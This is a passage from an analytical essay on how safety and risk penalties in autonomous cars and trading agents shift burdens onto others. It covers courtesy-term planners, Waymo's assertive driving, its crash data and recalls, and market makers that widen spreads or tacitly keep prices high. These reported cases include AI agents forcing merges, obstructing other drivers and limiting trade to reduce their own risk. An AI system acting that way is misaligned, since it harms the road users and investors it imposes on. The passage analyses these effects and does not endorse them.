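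A merge is forced if the driver behind could no longer safely refuse when deciding how to respond. A merging car that looks for a willing driver and backs off from an unwilling one leaves both free to refuse. Once the car is far enough into the lane that the driver behind must brake or hit it, that driver can no longer refuse safely. The same probing movement can lead to a forced merge or an agreed one. A success rate does not distinguish between them, and every driver in Saxena and colleagues' simulator brakes for a car directly ahead, so the two can look alike in the results.

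### The courtesy term

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) connects assertive driving with better prediction. A car that treats other drivers' plans as fixed has to stay out of their way, while one that can predict how people will react to its movements can count on them to brake. The paper notes that cars planning in this way had begun to cut people off and inch forward at intersections.

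Their remedy was a courtesy term, a part of the objective that charges the car for the inconvenience it causes another driver. The car minimises

C_R = C_self + λ_c · C_court

where C_self covers its own safety, speed, comfort and progress, and λ_c is the weight on courtesy. The courtesy term is

C_court = max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_H is the human driver's cost given what the car does, including the driver's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had in a comparison case. The "max" means that the car is penalized for making the driver worse off than in the comparison case but not rewarded for making the driver better off. Sun and colleagues based this on the finding in psychology that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Penalizing the car for all of C_H would also have included costs it had not caused.

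To calculate the term, the car needs to know the human's cost function. It also assumes that the human responds to its plan in the best available way and does not try to influence it in return. The researchers proposed three comparison cases:

- The car is not on the road at all.
- The car is there only to help, and does whatever gives the human the lowest cost.
- The car carries on as before, for example at a constant speed.

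In the lane-change and left-turn tests, all three produced the same result, because in each case the human would have driven on undisturbed. The simulations used a one-tenth-scale road. When both cars started at 0.85 m/s, a car with no courtesy term merged into a small gap and made the human brake. As λ_c rose, the car left a larger gap and the human braked less, until the human could keep a steady speed. When both started at 0.9 m/s, the courteous car slowed and merged behind the human. At the intersection, the car without the term turned left immediately and forced an oncoming driver to brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle until the driver passed.

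These tests compare the same planner with and without a penalty for the other driver's loss, so they are direct evidence that such a penalty can change who yields. This penalty covers the other driver's whole loss, of which safety is only one part. The human in the simulation always behaved as the planner predicted.

#### When the comparison decides who goes first

In a right-turn test, the car's behavior depended on the comparison case. A human wanted to turn right as the automated car approached from the left, going straight on. The human could have turned at once if the car had been absent or purely helpful, so under either comparison, making the human wait carried a high penalty and the car slowed down. When the comparison was the car carrying on at its previous speed, the human would have had to wait anyway. Waiting therefore counted as no added inconvenience, and the car went first.

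The comparison case acts as the reference behaviour, much as the baseline did on the sushi belt. If the car going straight has priority under traffic law, the first two comparisons penalise it for using that priority. The third avoids this but may be too lenient, because if a car is already driving aggressively, that can count as normal. A comparison based on the right of way would deal with both problems, but it was not one of the three.

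Courtesy to one driver can also mean obstructing another. In a further test, a blocked lane forced the automated car to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching, while a third vehicle waited behind the automated car. The courtesy term covered only the human driver. When its weight, λ_c, was high enough, the automated car reversed to stop the third vehicle from pulling out until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues presented this as collaborative behaviour but noted that it might not be practical on real roads. The third vehicle lost the option of pulling out, and the objective did not penalize that loss.

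#### Evidence from human drivers

The researchers also looked for courtesy in recordings of 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They used 100 of them to infer the objective that best explained the driving, once with a courtesy term and once without. On the other 53, the version with the term produced paths closer to the human drivers' paths and left larger gaps for the drivers behind. This suggests that people consider others' inconvenience when they merge, although a model can also fit better because it has more information about the driver behind.

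Like B's delay in the two-car merge, the courtesy term measures a driver's cost and leaves out the options the driver has lost.

### Counting only the car's risk, or everyone's

Safety objectives can also differ in whose risk they count. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) compares a "selfish" mode, which counts only the risk to the automated car, with an "ethical" mode, which counts the risk to every road user. Li and Okhrin trained and tested their system in a simulator that used recorded traffic from six American cities. Its objective is a safety objective in the strict sense, because the car maximises its driving reward while keeping a measure of expected harm within a limit.

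For each possible collision, risk is the probability of impact multiplied by the estimated harm. Harm depends on how much the impact changes a road user's speed, and the lighter party suffers the larger change. If a 1,500-kilogram car and a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle collide at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the formula gives a change of about 9.4 m/s for the cyclist and 0.6 m/s for the car. An objective that counts only harm to the car would give this collision little weight. Li and Okhrin's driving reward includes a separate 15-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, but it applies only after a collision.

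The ethical cost is a weighted sum of three parts:

J_ethic = ω_B · J_B + ω_E · J_E + ω_M · J_M

J_B is the average risk across road users, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. J_M depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Suppose one manoeuvre gives A a risk of 1 and B a risk of 5, while another gives each of them a risk of 3. The selfish cost favours the first manoeuvre. J_B is 3 for both, but J_E is 4 for the first and 0 for the second, so J_E favours the second.

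Li and Okhrin report that their method lowered ethical risk compared with baseline methods while maintaining driving performance. An objective of this kind discourages a car from protecting itself by endangering others, but does much less to discourage it from making them brake. If B brakes in good time, the risk to both cars falls, and so does the ethical cost. Neither mode includes B's lost time.

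The risk estimate for pedestrians and cyclists uses their recorded paths, with some random error added, without assuming that they will stop for the car. This discourages forcing, because the estimated risk of cutting in front of a cyclist is still high even if the cyclist would probably brake.

### Rewards for the whole road

Other recent designs do include lost time, usually as a total for the road. In *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control*, Bin Mohaya and Seiler (2026) trained 16 automated cars with a shared reward. It deducts 40 points per collision, and also deducts points for time that any vehicle spends below a minimum speed and for each car's departure from its desired speed. It adds points for average speed on the highway and on the merging road. The shared reward therefore falls if A makes B brake.

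However, the total doesn't depend on who caused the delay, and its weights partly determine who gives way. Each metre per second of average speed earns 0.9 points on the merging road but only 0.5 on the highway. Taken alone, these terms favour slowing the highway traffic by 1 m/s to let the merging traffic go 1 m/s faster, although road law normally gives priority to the highway. The other terms may outweigh this, and an average for a few merging cars is not directly comparable with an average for many highway cars.

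*Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) uses a roadside unit to give automated cars information about speeds, densities and queues along the road. The reward has six parts: traffic efficiency, safety, comfort, queue length, avoiding deadlock and limiting lane changes. Efficiency includes the average speed of the whole road segment, so a human driver slowing down also affects it. The safety part penalises a car for coming within 12 metres of the car ahead or behind in the target lane. This discourages tight cut-ins, but the automated car can end the penalty either by moving away or by making the car behind drop back.

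The table compares the results of Z-Merge and three other methods with 60% of the cars automated. Speed is the average for all vehicles, and the collision rate is the share of automated cars that hit another vehicle.

| Method | Average speed | Collision rate | Successful merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Merge | 23.28 m/s | 2.66% | 93.25% |
| Lane changes only | 18.10 m/s | 2.14% | 89.51% |
| Gap adjustment only | 9.12 m/s | 0.07% | 59.36% |
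| Both, using local information | 22.38 m/s | 6.21% | 82.61% |

Adjusting gaps had by far the lowest collision rate, but it was also the slowest method, and its queues got longer as the share of automated cars rose. Automated cars on the highway slowed down to make room, but this was not purely own-conduct safety because the cars behind them had to slow down too. Among the merging studies, this is the clearest case of a very low collision rate occurring alongside a large loss of movement for others. It does not show that a collision penalty caused the loss, because the comparison was between control methods, not safety objectives.

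### CARGO and avoidable risk

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) keeps almost the same four-part reward that Chen and colleagues used, and adds a separate safety cost that covers traffic behind the car as well as ahead. Each automated car is penalised for collisions, and also receives a penalty that grows as the time to a possible collision with its nearest neighbour in either direction gets shorter. If B is 20 metres behind A and closing at 5 m/s, they are 4 seconds from a collision, and this second penalty for A is 1/4 before weighting. Once B has braked to A's speed, it is zero. The safety cost therefore includes the danger of cutting in, but not the speed B lost by removing that danger.

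CARGO also estimates how much each car contributed to avoidable risk. During training, a model generates eight possible futures for each action the car could have taken, and CARGO averages the penalties from the worst two. CARGO then compares the car's actual action with a safer reference policy, which gives more weight to lower-risk actions but stays close to how the car currently drives. Any extra risk, to the car itself or to other automated cars, counts as that car's responsibility. When an update would break the safety limits, cars with more responsibility must reduce their risk more.

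The training reward also gives a car points for influencing other automated cars, either by making their helpful actions more likely or by making their harmful actions less likely. "Helpful" here means good for the combined reward of the automated cars. A car could therefore earn points for discouraging another from braking to let a human driver in, if braking would lower that combined reward. Teng and colleagues did not report whether this happened.

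In dense traffic, with four or five automated cars and as many human-driven ones, CARGO had collisions in 4.67% of test episodes (14 of 300). The baseline with the fewest collisions, the method of Chen and colleagues, had them in 10.67% (32 of 300), so CARGO's rate was 56.23% lower. With CARGO, all the ramp cars merged without a collision in 31% of episodes, compared with 18.67% for the best baseline. In the remaining 64% of CARGO's episodes, nobody crashed but at least one car failed to merge.

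Average speed in dense traffic was 21.97 m/s when the safety burden was shared according to responsibility. When the researchers instead required the same risk reduction from every automated car, average speed fell to 13.90 m/s, successful episodes fell to 13% and collisions rose to 6.67%. This is good evidence that who has to adjust matters in simulation, although the system assigned responsibility for risk and not for delay.

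The average speeds reported for CARGO and Z-Merge both include human drivers, so a general slowdown would lower both. Neither study separately reports how much the drivers already on the highway lost. In 2018, Sun and colleagues measured that kind of loss for one simulated driver. It rose when the automated car cut in and fell as the weight on courtesy increased.

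## Assertive and hesitant robotaxis

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, face the merging problem on real streets. People have complained both that they push in and that they hold up traffic. Most of these complaints concern Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The evidence comes from news reports, Waymo's crash statistics and regulators' documents. It doesn't test a safety objective or show how Waymo's software weighs safety against delay, so it can't establish that a safety objective caused any particular manoeuvre.

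### The change in driving style

For years Waymo's cars were known for giving way, but that had changed by late 2025. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo also wants its cars to blend in and be more predictable. Predictability may well make them safer, but Ludwick's two reasons concern traffic flow and growth.

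Ludwick's example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymos now do the same.

Suppose the truck stays for four minutes and five cars are stuck behind the Waymo. If the Waymo waits, those five drivers lose a combined 20 minutes. If it goes around the truck, one oncoming driver may have to slow down for a few seconds. In this example, the assertive car delays other people much less than the passive one, although it delays a different driver.

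Passengers had also noticed the drawbacks of passive driving. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, told Bindley that one once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Jeffries now finds the cars manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass closer to another car than a human would.

### Taking space and breaking rules

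In some of the reported incidents, a Waymo took space or time from someone else. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk when a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of the car. William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, which leaves the pedestrian less room to stop or turn back. Neither account mentions anyone having to hurry or step aside, so the loss may have been small.

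Bindley also described a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop that set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Drivers on the cross street had to wait, but the other car was already in their way, so the Waymo may not have delayed them any further. Another driver, Sophia Yen, followed two Waymos through a tunnel and saw them change lanes at the same time. Yen compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver but did not report having to brake.

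In other incidents, the cars plainly broke traffic rules. Police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo that had made a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it. A few seconds after the incident at the four-way stop, the same car changed lanes without signalling. One resident said a friend had described a Waymo slowing at an intersection without fully stopping, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop.

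Breaking a traffic rule and restricting other road users are different failures. An illegal U-turn on an empty road restricts no one, and a car can crowd a pedestrian without clearly breaking a rule. An unsignalled lane change may do both, because it gives the driver behind less time to react. A count of traffic tickets would therefore be a poor measure of how much a robotaxi restricts other people.

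People also adapt to how the cars drive. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, a transcript of an NPR interview, Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the other car go. Drivers who knew this could safely go first, but that habit is riskier after the change, and an update can change a whole fleet's behaviour within weeks. Schreiber said the accelerating car caught him off guard. To find out whether pedestrians now hang back from Waymos, researchers would need to observe the same crossings before and after an update, with human-driven cars for comparison.

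### Hesitation can block others too

A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can restrict other drivers more than an assertive one does. In May 2026 a woman posted a video of herself stuck at a traffic light behind two Waymos that did not move. According to Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*, she waited 50 minutes, through ten green lights, before calling 911, with a line of cars behind her. If ten drivers had each waited that long, they would have lost more than eight hours in total.

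Whether this was suppression depends on why the cars stopped, though the drivers behind lost 50 minutes regardless. If the cars stopped because their software calculated that proceeding was too risky, they were reducing their own risk by blocking a road that other people were using. If a component had failed, it was an ordinary breakdown.

Robotaxis were obstructing traffic well before Waymo's change in driving style became news. Tech Brew's *In San Francisco, robotaxis navigate more than just steep streets* (2023) describes a reporter's ride in a Waymo that turned left across a lane where traffic had slowed for a pedestrian. The car was still halfway through the turn when traffic started moving again, and other drivers honked.

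More assertive cars can also block each other. In December 2025, three Waymos obstructed a San Francisco street after two of them apparently touched. MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* links the standoff to the update meant to make the cars more assertive, but the timing alone doesn't show that the update caused it.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. On 24 September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. It compares the number of crashes the cars had, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

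| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, those that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent, and those that injured motorcyclists were 82% less frequent. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, but about 58 would be expected from human drivers, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

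The human rates come from police crash reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo's cars operate, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts these rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of them are not reported to police. The human rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how a Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.

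The record shows no sign that assertive driving has led to an increase in serious crashes. Waymo's figure for the reduction in such crashes was 91% when Bindley reported on the change in December 2025, and it has improved slightly since then. But the totals combine miles driven before and after the change, and there are few serious crashes, so the small improvement is weak evidence about the effect of driving style.

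### What the crash rate leaves out

A rate of crashes per mile, like the crash total in the two-car merge, doesn't count forced braking, lost gaps or delay. A Waymo that stands at a traffic light for 50 minutes adds no crashes and no miles, so the rate stays the same however many people are waiting behind it.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out some crashes, because it counts only those involving contact with a Waymo. If a driver brakes hard to avoid a Waymo and a lorry hits that driver from behind, the crash is left out as long as nothing touches the Waymo. This is true even if the company has to report the crash to the federal regulator because its car allegedly contributed. Waymo has a fair reason for this rule. Police data don't count untouched vehicles either, so including them for Waymo alone would make its cars look worse than human drivers. But the rule excludes a kind of crash that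 a Waymo could cause by forcing another driver to brake.

The breakdown by crash type gives limited evidence about what happens behind the cars. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected of human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the expected human total.

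In a two-car front-to-rear crash, one car hits the other from behind. A robotaxi that never ran into the car ahead but got hit from behind as often as the average human driver would therefore have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as a human, which is close to what Waymo reports. This result can be explained without Waymos cutting in or stopping suddenly, but it doesn't rule that out, because the totals combine crashes in which the Waymo hit another car with those in which it was hit.

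### Recalls and the freeway ban

American regulators have acted on several specific failures since late 2025. The main federal regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where the car may drive, and Waymo can make either change itself because it owns the cars.

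| Date | Action | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Recall of 3,067 vehicles | Driving on before a stopped school bus was ready |
| January 2026 | NHTSA investigation | A Waymo that struck a child near a school |
| April 2026 | Waymo decides on a recall | Driving onto flooded roads |
| June 2026 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles | Entering freeway construction zones |
| 11 November 2026 | California DMV bars Waymo from freeways | Repeated entries into construction zones |
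| 19 November 2026 | Recall of 4,488 vehicles | Entering closed freeway lanes |
| 19 November 2026 | Separate recall | Responding to people directing traffic by hand |

None of the reports for the first three recalls lists assertive driving as the cause. The flooding case, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), began when an empty Waymo detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury and opens an investigation, but makes no finding about the cause.

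#### School buses

The school-bus recall involved a feature meant to stop Waymos from getting in the way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that a Waymo would slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The software could then wrongly classify the car as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the Waymo would drive on while the bus was still signalling traffic to stop.

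The feature had existed for some time, but the fault appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September, the same month that Yen and the San Bruno police saw the driving that Bindley described. Despite the timing, the recall report gives a cause other than assertiveness. Like a courtesy term, the feature gave weight to another vehicle's delay, and in these cases that weight overrode a rule protecting children.

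Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it installed a fix that made its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, and most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place.

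#### Construction zones

The June 2026 recall is more closely linked to safety objectives. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, which may both apply. The software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or it had failed to recognise the construction zone. If it had prioritised other hazards, a car trying to avoid one danger moved into space set aside for road workers. However, the report doesn't identify those hazards or say how many of the entries each reason explains. The concern is also about the risk to workers, not about restrictions on what they could do.

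Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

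Two days later the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the same department had expanded the area where the company could operate, CBS News reported. By 17 November Waymo had also paused freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. When Waymo filed the November recall, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

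#### Police directing traffic

The DMV also cited an encounter on Interstate 280 on 6 November. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, holding back vehicles so that crews could clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars until an officer swerved across to close it. The officers stopped the Waymo from going ahead, but they were holding back every other driver too, so they were enforcing a common rule. If the car had got through, it could have reached a stretch of road that crews believed was clear of traffic.

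In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan sees such cases as part of a wider difficulty, which is that driving involves social interaction as well as following rules. The other November recall concerned police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand at intersections. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for that recall on 6 November, before filing the recall.

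California's new rules also give officials more power over cars that get in the way. Emergency officials can tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area or remove it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that doesn't comply may face permit restrictions or a suspension. The rules also let police cite a driverless car for a traffic violation, which they could not do when the Waymo made its U-turn in San Bruno.

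## Trading agents that lower their risk by limiting trade

Simulated trading lets researchers strengthen one risk penalty, keep everything else the same and see how other traders are affected. This allows a closer test than reports of robotaxi behaviour, which rarely show which objective caused it. Most of these trading experiments study market makers, which continuously offer both to buy and to sell a security. The penalty is a safety objective meant to limit the market maker's own losses.

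Suppose a share trades at about $100. A market maker offers to buy at $99.99, its bid, and to sell at $100.01, its ask. It earns the 2-cent gap, called the bid-ask spread, whenever one investor sells it a share and another buys one. But orders rarely arrive in matching pairs. If investors sell the maker 500 more shares than they buy from it, it holds an inventory of 500 shares. A $1 fall in the price then costs it $500, as much as it earns on 25,000 matched pairs.

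*Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways a market maker can reduce this risk while staying in the market. The maker can hedge by trading away some of its inventory at someone else's prices, which is own-conduct safety because the maker pays the cost. It can also skew its prices to attract orders that offset its inventory. For example, a maker with too many shares lowers its ask, which gives buyers a better deal. A third method is to widen the spread so that fewer investors trade.

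### Why an inventory penalty can widen the spread

Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard form of the penalty. Every 30 seconds their agent receives

r = (1/M) · (cash flow + change in inventory value − γ|Q|)

where Q is the inventory, γ is the weight on the penalty and M is the most the agent may have on offer at once. The formula has no term for investors who wanted to trade and could not.

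Han (2022), in *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?*, penalises changes in inventory instead:

r = income from trades − ξ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)²

Here yₜ is the inventory after period t, and ξ is the maker's aversion to inventory risk.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this second penalty can favour a wide spread. If the maker sets its bid and ask one tick (the smallest price step) from the midpoint, an average of 12 buy and 12 sell orders arrive per period. If it sets them two ticks away, only 5 of each arrive. When orders arrive independently at random (as a Poisson process), the expected squared change in inventory equals the average total number of orders.

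| Distance from midpoint | Orders | Income | Expected squared change | Reward, ξ = 0 | Reward, ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tick | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 ticks | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The penalty acts like a charge of ξ on every order. When ξ is above about 0.29, the maker does better with the wide spread. The maker then earns 4 ticks less, investors place 14 fewer orders, and those who still trade pay twice as much.

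An order that brings the inventory back towards zero reduces the first penalty but adds to Han's, which counts any change in inventory. Han's penalty is therefore more likely to discourage trade.

### The 2022 simulation

Han simulated two market makers dealing in one stock. In each period, each maker offered 20 shares on each side of the market, at four prices from one to four ticks from the midpoint. It chose one price for 70% of the shares and put 10% at each of the other three. Investors were less likely to trade when prices were worse. The exchange paid makers a rebate of 0.2 ticks per share traded and charged investors 0.25 ticks. The makers learned by trial and error, without communicating. Han ran each setting 20 times.

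The table shows averages for one side of the market. The net fee is what the maker receives on each order, including the rebate. The investor pays 0.05 ticks more.

| Inventory aversion, ξ | Orders per maker per period | Net fee (ticks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.484 | 1.248 |
| 0.1 | 11.740 | 1.206 |
| 0.2 | 8.031 | 1.811 |
| 0.3 | 7.132 | 1.958 |

Between the lowest and highest settings, orders fell by 38% and the net fee rose by 57%. Most of the fall in orders came between 0.1 and 0.2, as makers moved from prices one tick away to two ticks away. There were slightly more orders at 0.1 than at 0, but the difference is small compared with the variation in the results.

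The makers lost little income. The average fee multiplied by the average number of orders was about 14.3 ticks per side at the lowest setting and 14.0 at the highest. Investors bore nearly all of the cost, through worse prices and missed trades.

Han suggests two reasons for the change. Wide spreads attract fewer orders, so inventory changes less often. The penalty may also have weakened competition. When both makers quote two ticks away, a maker that improves its price on only one side would attract unbalanced orders and incur a large penalty. The only attractive way to undercut is to improve both prices at once, which a learning maker is less likely to discover.

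The pursuit of profit can also widen spreads in this model. With no rebate and ξ at only 0.05, the makers settled two ticks away because that was the most profitable choice. The rebate narrowed the spread, and strong inventory aversion largely reversed that effect.

The number of trades can also be a poor guide to what investors lose, because trading can increase even as fees rise. When Han made the stock's price more volatile, investors became more eager to trade and makers charged them more. Orders rose from 6.905 to 12.848, and the net fee rose from 1.200 to 2.127.

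### Penalties that reduce risk at less cost to others

Too large a penalty on risk can stop an agent from trading. Ganesh and colleagues tested three penalties on swings in the value of a market maker's inventory, with weights chosen by trial and error to keep the agent trading. All three made the inventory smaller and steadier. With a very large penalty, the agent set its spread so high that it stopped trading. Cheridito and Weiss started their agent with a policy that was unlikely to hold back orders, partly to keep it from learning never to trade. Simulated cars that began training in dense traffic had a similar problem when they learned to stay on the ramp.

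In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) tested ten penalty strengths from 0 to 100. As the penalty grew, the maker generally quoted wider spreads, traded fewer shares and hedged more. A mild penalty increased profit: the maker's cash and shares gained 28.05% in value at a strength of 0.2, compared with 24.5% with no penalty. At 0.2 the maker had sold, on average, 183 more shares than it had bought, while an agent whose reward ignored inventory held 16,569 shares. Stronger penalties greatly reduced this maker's profit, unlike that of Han's makers. The gain fell to 1.72% at a strength of 1, and at 5 the maker made a small loss.

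Cheridito and Weiss found that the penalty greatly reduced risk and moderately reduced income. In a market where the other traders acted at random and the agent could offer two lots at a time (a lot is the smallest tradable quantity), the standard deviation of its cash flow fell from 8.20 to 2.81 and the average fell from 7.95 to 6.03. The penalised agent almost always kept orders in the market, and nearly all of its completed trades came from orders placed at the best available prices. When it held many shares, it placed most of its orders on the selling side, so it controlled risk partly by skewing. But the researchers did not compare the number of trades with and without the penalty, so the lost income could reflect fewer trades or less profitable ones.

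Nand and Guney (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, trained one agent on profit alone and penalised another when its cash fell below a floor or its inventory rose above a ceiling. The penalised agent generally quoted a tighter spread and earned more. The profit-only agent's reward stayed flat for long periods, and Nand and Guney think it was using its spread to discourage trades it expected to lose money on.

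The form of the penalty may explain the difference from Han's result. Nand and Guney's agent incurs no penalty while it stays within its two limits, and selling shares helps it meet both. Trade can therefore reduce its penalty, whereas in Han's model every unbalanced period increases the penalty. Nand and Guney simulated only one stock, with simple random buyers and sellers, so their result suggests that penalties can either widen or narrow spreads, but it is weaker evidence that they usually narrow them.

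*Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) reports another case in which an agent lost less without quoting less. Lejmi redesigned a market-making agent using data from Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of future events. The new agent quoted more often than an earlier system retrained on the same data, and lost less on unseen data. Lejmi changed the agent's observations, actions and risk constraints together, so the result doesn't show what the constraints contributed.

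Risk aversion can even lead a market maker to offer some investors a much better price. Ganesh and colleagues also built a rule-based market maker and varied its risk aversion. In one test, the risk-averse version always quoted a price on one side that was a fifth as far from the midpoint as the exchange's, to attract orders that would offset its inventory.

### A worse offer or a lost option

A market maker that widens its spread withdraws a voluntary offer, like the taxi firm that keeps its cars in the depot. Investors can still trade with anyone else who is willing, so how much they lose depends on who else is in the market.

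When investors can turn to competing market makers, a maker that widens its spread reduces its own trading without stopping investors from trading. Suppose three makers quote prices 1, 1.2 and 1.5 ticks from the midpoint, and the cheapest moves to 3 ticks. An investor now pays 1.2 ticks instead of 1. Fernández Vicente's simulation worked this way, with 50 investors who always chose the cheapest of three makers. The simulator in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) shares incoming orders among makers according to how aggressively they quote, so an order that a cautious maker misses can go to a competitor.

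Competition protects investors only if a market maker can earn more by offering a better price. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2021) gives an example in which two market makers charge 0.8 and split each order, earning 0.4 each. If the only lower price is 0.1, a maker that undercuts wins the whole order but earns just 0.1, so neither has a reason to undercut. If the only lower price is 0.41, undercutting earns 0.41, slightly more than sharing. An inventory penalty could help sustain the high price in the first case and help lower it in the second.

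Adding market makers may help, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2022 simulation with no rebate, increasing the number of makers from four to six cut the net fee from 1.877 to 1.061 ticks and raised orders per maker from 9.075 to 12.965. But Han proved that in the 2021 model, spreads can stay above the lowest level even with an unlimited number of makers.

#### When one maker dominates

If the market maker that moved from 1 tick to 3 is the only one, investors must pay 2 ticks more or give up the trade. They lose as much as if someone had blocked them from a better offer. But the maker has withdrawn only its own offer, and investors could not have traded on those terms without it, so this is still a withdrawal unless the maker caused the lack of alternatives.

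A market maker suppresses other agents if it reduces its risk by keeping competitors out or by stopping investors from trading directly with each other. A maker that has promised to keep quoting prices also differs from one that hasn't, because others may be relying on the promise.

#### When all makers withdraw together

Makers with similar penalties are likely to react in the same way to the same event. If a wave of selling leaves them all with too many shares, each has a reason to lower its bid or buy less, just when many investors want to sell. Fixed limits can make this worse. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* gives every maker an inventory limit on each side, and if they all reached the limit on shares held, none could buy more. Investors would then be unable to sell, even though each maker had withdrawn only its own offer.

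Han's 2022 simulation is close to this situation. Its two makers supplied the whole market and had the same inventory aversion, and investors could trade only with them, at the prices they set. If every maker keeps its spread wide, Han writes, "investors have no choice but to accept the transaction costs". The 38% fall in orders therefore shows what can happen when all the makers become more cautious together, but it gives little evidence about one cautious maker among many competitors.

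Han concludes that exchanges need to pay larger rebates when market makers are more averse to inventory risk. This is a natural remedy, since market makers are free to withdraw their service and need an incentive to keep providing it.

### Driving rivals out

Paying for a service doesn't help when one firm is removing the others that could provide it. In predatory pricing, a firm sets prices low enough to drive competitors out, then raises them. In *Algorithmic Predation*, Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025) tested whether reinforcement-learning agents would adopt this strategy.

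They simulated three firms selling the same product over four rounds. A firm with demand D, price p and unit cost c sells D − p units and earns

(p − c)(D − p)

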